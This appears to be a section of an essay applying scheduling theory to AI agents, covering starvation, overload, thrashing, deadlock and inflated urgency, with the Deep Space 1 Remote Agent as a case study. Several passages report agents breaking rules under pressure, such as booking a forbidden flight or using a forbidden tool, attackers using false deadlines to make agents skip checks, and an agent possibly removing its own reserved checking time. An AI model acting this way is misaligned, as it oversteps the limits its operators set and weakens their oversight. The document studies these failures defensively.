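The evidence from AI agents is indirect. In She's simulation of a heavy load, a priority queue starved 220 of 280 requests, and serving them in order of arrival starved 274. Ranking can't have been the main cause, because serving in order of arrival never lets a newer request overtake an older one. More likely, stuck jobs kept their slots. She's own scheduler, which clears stuck jobs and applies periodic boosts, starved none of the requests, but 269 were still delayed by more than 30 seconds.

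*Astraea* (2025) describes another cause of starvation, in which a scheduler favours the step that looks best at the moment and other requests can starve while that step waits for an outside service. But none of this shows an agent neglecting its own checks. The 2026 test in which one model left many tasks unstarted doesn't show this either, because that model worked on one task at a time.

Aging is easy to add. *Chimera* (2026), a scheduler for multi-agent systems, counts how many times in a row it has passed over each request. When the count exceeds a limit, the request moves ahead of all normal ones for a fixed number of rounds and then returns to its old rank. In *Ranking Before Serving* (2025), a guard against starvation slightly raised the average delay but considerably reduced the 90th-percentile delay, which only the slowest tenth of requests exceed.

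Aging works less well in a lasting overload. Every old task eventually rises to the top, so tasks increasingly run in the order they arrived, and the scheduler no longer puts vital work ahead of trivial work.

Reserved time avoids this problem. Suppose the agent sets aside 6 minutes of every hour for undated goals. The reservation then behaves like a recurring task with a running time Cₛ of 6 minutes and a period Tₛ of 60. Under Liu and Layland's assumptions, EDF still meets every deadline if the dated work, with utilisation U, satisfies:

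U + Cₛ/Tₛ ≤ 1

Work with deadlines can therefore use up to 90% of the time. A reservation guarantees how much checking the agent can do each day, whereas aging guarantees only that a check will eventually start. *Justitia* (2025) aims for a related guarantee for agents that share a language model, by limiting how much worse any agent can do than it would with an equal share.

The time reserved for checks has to stay reserved when the agent is busy. If urgent work can use that time, the checks will lose it in the weeks when mistakes are most likely.

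### Too much work and a deadline

During an overload, an agent that always takes whatever is due next will keep working on goals it can no longer finish on time. The evidence for this domino effect comes from simulated schedulers. The remedy is to drop some goals based on their value and order the rest by deadline. An AI agent was doing something similar in 1999.

NASA's Remote Agent was a program that briefly controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1. Its operators gave it goals instead of step-by-step commands, including photographing more asteroids than it had time for. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) lists rejecting low-priority goals that the agent couldn't achieve as one of the experiment's aims, and reports that the experiment met all its aims.

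Language-model agents have also collapsed under load, but for a different reason. In April 2026, HiveMind's developers ran 11 coding agents that shared one connection to a model provider. Three failed after each had used about 45,000 tokens. The provider had enough capacity to serve all 11 one after another, and the developers say that starting the agents 5 seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

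In later tests with simulated agents, groups of 5 had no failures, but in groups of 10 or more without a scheduler, 72–100% of the agents failed. In a replay of the incident, 81.8% of the agents still failed when the only safeguard was a limit on simultaneous requests. Automatic retries made the biggest difference. Since nothing was ranking the requests, urgency can't have caused this collapse.

A deadline can also lead an agent to break a rule. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that has to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without using a plane. The agent finds that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, checks for alternatives, and then books a flight "as an exception". No plan satisfies both the deadline and the rule, so the agent faces a kind of overload. If it ranks by urgency, it will keep the goal with a deadline and drop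 the rule, which has none. Without the urgent wording, the agent refused and explained that no permitted route was available.

Jiang and Tang measured this in travel planning, web browsing, tool use and a medical setting:

| Model | Rule checks passed, low pressure | Rule checks passed, high pressure | Goals reached, low pressure | Goals reached, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
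| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |

All four models broke more rules under pressure. GPT-4o also reached more goals, as we would expect if it was breaking rules to reach them. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached fewer, so an agent can break more rules without reaching more goals. The pressures included failing tools, shortages and pleading users as well as deadlines, so we can't attribute the whole change to time pressure.

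*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) treats time as one of six kinds of pressure. Others include shortage of money and the prospect of gaining power. In each of the 5,874 scenarios, the agent has a safe tool and a forbidden tool that would do the same job. The safe tool always returns an error. The agent then receives increasingly forceful messages until it uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out.

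All six kinds of pressure made models more likely to use the forbidden tool, so time pressure doesn't seem to be special. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score for choosing it under pressure was 79.0%. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, even though its warnings stayed the same.

The safe tool never works, so an agent can obey the rule only by leaving the job undone. This makes the test artificial but also relevant to overloads, in which an agent has to accept missing some of its goals.

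Jiang and Tang hid the urgency and the failed attempts from the agent's planner. Under high pressure, this raised the share of rule checks that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed from 46.8% to 55.8%, but GPT-4o's share rose only from 54.5% to 56.1%. Asking GPT-4o to first criticise its own plan lowered its share slightly, to 52.9%. A planner without access to deadlines can't schedule by them, so this remedy needs a separate scheduler, like the separate manager in MASA-CIRCA.

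Keeping such rules out of the ranking is probably safer. If a safety check competes with other tasks for time, the agent may skip it to meet a deadline. Building the rule into the tool, for example by making a booking tool reject all flight bookings, prevents this.

### Planning instead of working

An agent that falls behind may re-plan, which can put it further behind. Suppose a message arrives every 10 minutes with a new goal that needs 6 minutes of work, or 60% of the agent's time. After every message, the agent also re-plans everything, which takes half a minute for each open goal.

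| Open goals | Minutes spent planning | Minutes left for work | Change in unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 minutes less |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | None |
| 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 minutes more |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 6 minutes more |

The agent catches up when it has fewer than 8 open goals, but with more than 8 it falls further behind after each message, and the growing list takes even longer to re-plan. At 20 goals, it spends all its time planning and finishes nothing. A short burst of messages that raises the list from 7 goals to 9 is enough to start this, and the agent won't recover when the burst ends.

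Re-planning after every third message would prevent the collapse. With 12 open goals, the agent would then spend 6 minutes in every 30 planning and 24 working, while only 18 minutes of new work arrived. The tipping point would rise from 8 goals to 24. But a new goal might wait 20 minutes before the agent considered it, so the agent would also need something like the nursemaid's filter to let emergencies through.

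Engineers have measured thrashing in the servers that run language-model agents. A server stores intermediate results for the text each agent has read, so that it doesn't have to process the text again. *CONCUR* (2026) explains that when an agent pauses to use a tool, the server may delete that agent's results to make room for another agent. When the paused agent resumes, the server has to recompute them, and may have to delete another agent's results to fit them. According to *ThunderAgent* (2026), this can make requests take up to 7.14 times as long. *CONCUR* addresses the problem by controlling how many agents run at once.

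There is less evidence about thrashing in an agent's own planning. Two months before the Remote Agent's flight, its developers had to compress a six-day test into two days. This removed the spare time between activities, so the planner had to undo more of its choices. Nayak and colleagues report that the planner's search was sometimes "thrashing" and couldn't produce a plan within the time limit. They redesigned the test to avoid the worst combinations of activities. After running 88 further cases, they concluded that the planner would fail at only about 0.5% of possible starting times.

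This planner had trouble with a single crowded schedule, whereas the example is about re-planning after each new goal. In the closest of the 2026 tests, agents completed fewer tasks when results kept interrupting their work. That fits the prediction, but the difference was small and could have other causes.

### The Remote Agent deadlock

The Remote Agent program took control of Deep Space 1 at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May 1999. It made a plan, revised it after a simulated fault in a camera switch, turned the spacecraft to photograph asteroids and started the ion engine. At around 7:00 the next morning, the engineers noticed that it had not ordered the engine to stop. The part of the program that carried out plans had halted, although the spacecraft and the rest of the program were working normally.

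Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how two of the program's tasks had come to wait for each other. Call them A and B:

1. A checks a counter to see whether B has sent a new signal. The counter hasn't changed, so A is about to go to sleep until the next signal.
2. Before A falls asleep, B sends its signal.
3. A falls asleep and misses the signal.
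4. B waits for a signal from A, which A will send only after it wakes.

Priority ceilings wouldn't have prevented this deadlock, because neither task was waiting for a lock that the other held. The program needed one more lock to make A's check and its going to sleep a single critical section, so that B couldn't send a signal between them.

The fault occurred only if B acted in a very short gap, and it hadn't appeared in thousands of opportunities on the ground. NASA researchers had found the same kind of mistake in another part of the program two years earlier, using a model checker, a tool that works through every order in which the tasks could run. The developers wrote the faulty section after that check had ended.

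After the flight, some of the same researchers looked for the error without knowing where it was. They received the code on a Friday and demonstrated the deadlock by Sunday morning, partly because they recognised the pattern from 1997.

The developers found the fault within a day and wrote a repair. The mission's managers decided not to send it because they thought it needed more testing. They let the Remote Agent run a new six-hour test without the repair, since the fault was unlikely to recur, and the developers prepared a procedure in case it did. The test achieved the remaining aims of the experiment. This choice was reasonable for six hours under close supervision, but it would have been much harder to defend for an agent that had to run for months.

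Groups of language models can deadlock. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested five models on the classic dining philosophers puzzle. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs both forks beside it to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at the same moment, the group deadlocks and nobody can eat.

When all the agents acted at once, random moves led to deadlock in 13% of games. The models did worse, from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the result for GPT-5.2 is too uncertain to distinguish from chance. A likely reason is that copies of the same model, in the same situation, tend to make the same move, and identical moves are what cause the deadlock. The researchers then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

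| Change | Games that ended in deadlock |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% |
| An instruction to consider what the others will do | 5% |
| An instruction that half the agents reach right first and the others left | 0% |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% |

The instruction about left and right works because some neighbours then reach for the same fork first. The one who misses it holds no fork, which leaves its other fork free for someone else. Each of these changes was tested in only 20 or 30 games, so the true rate could be as high as about 16% even where the observed rate was 0%.

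The test may exaggerate the danger because it records a deadlock as soon as every fork is in use and no agent has two, even though the agents could still put their forks down. All five models date from 2025. But agents that share files or accounts can deadlock in the same way, and a rule for which agent takes which resource first adds almost no overhead.

The puzzle should be easy when players take turns, and four of the six players, including the random one, never deadlocked in that version. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of games. In those games it chose to wait on about 36% of its moves, and time ran out even though the agents never formed the usual circle in which each holds one fork. A deadlock detector that checks only for such circles would miss this failure, but a time limit on waiting would catch it.

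### When the sender sets the rank

Anyone who can mark a task as urgent has a reason to do so. Suppose ten people share an agent, and one of them marks every request as urgent. The agent serves that person first, so the others start doing the same. Once all ten do it, the agent is back to serving requests in order of arrival and can no longer use the label to identify a real emergency. This can happen even if everyone is honest, because most people see their own work as fairly pressing.

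Agents can inflate urgency too. HiveMind gives agents tools for submitting tasks and handling priorities, so an agent could presumably mark its own subtasks as critical.

The 2026 negotiation experiment showed that a phrase about urgency can change an agent's behaviour even when it gives no information about the time left. Attackers can exploit this. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which generates safety tests for agents, includes attackers who mention a deadline to persuade an agent to trust a summary instead of checking the original records. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), one simulated client interrupts a careful plan and presses the agent to skip steps, while another dismisses testing by saying "if it runs, we'll trust it". Agents resisted open pushback in 5 of 7 cases, but in those cases the right response was fairly obvious.

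In each of these tests, the false urgency leads the agent to skip a check. Checks are easy to skip because they usually have no deadline of their own and skipping one causes no immediate problem.

A designer can ask senders for a deadline instead of a rank. A false deadline is easier to detect, because the system can record whether the sender used the result by then. The designer can also give each sender a limited number of urgent marks, so that a sender who wastes one has fewer left. OpenClaw's limit on overtaking reduces the benefit of an inflated rank to a head start of at most 30 seconds. The same limit applies to real emergencies, so such a system needs a separate route for them, open only to trusted senders.

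### Where the analogy could fail

One objection to these predictions is that they treat an agent's goals like independent jobs on a processor, but goals aren't independent. A single phone call may serve two goals, and finishing one goal may create another. These dependencies weaken scheduling theory's guarantees. *Astraea* proves that even scheduling the workflows of language-model agents is NP-hard.

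But inversion and deadlock happen because tasks depend on one another, so they are more likely when goals are more entangled. The theory is weaker where one step helps several goals. GUS values each chain of tasks separately, so it would not add up the value of everything the phone call makes possible, and an agent that followed it might make the call too late.

An agent rarely knows how long its work will take or what it is worth. In the tests of *Presage*, 60% of the agents had simple jobs and 10% had complex ones. The existing schedulers couldn't tell them apart in advance, so long jobs held up many short ones. *Presage* therefore uses a range of likely running times instead of a single estimate.

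Uncertainty about how long tasks will take or how much they matter is a serious problem for admission tests and for rules like D-over, which compare values and running times. It is a much smaller problem for aging, reserved time, limits on overtaking, or a fixed order for taking shared resources, because none of these requires either estimate. Uncertainty also makes overloads harder to foresee, so it is no reason to expect fewer failures.

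The hardest objection to answer is that a capable agent can rewrite its own schedule. Unlike a job on a processor, which can't change its priority, an agent can notice that it is stuck, give up a resource, ask for more time or start ten copies of itself. The dining philosophers results partly support this, since three rounds of discussion prevented every deadlock.

Running extra copies of an agent doesn't help when they are all waiting for the same login or one person's approval. Greater intelligence can't overcome the worst-case limit that Baruah and colleagues proved for schedulers that don't know the future, though an intelligent agent may still do much better than a simple rule in ordinary cases.

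An agent that can rewrite its schedule can also remove the time reserved for checks. We shouldn't count on reflection to prevent this, since GPT-4o broke slightly more rules under pressure when it criticised its own plan first. The reserved time is safer if the agent can't change it. Sharma and Shah propose treating an agent's reasoning as proposals that a separate program accepts or rejects by fixed rules. Such a program could keep an hour free for checks every day, but it would have more trouble telling whether the agent had used the hour to check anything properly.
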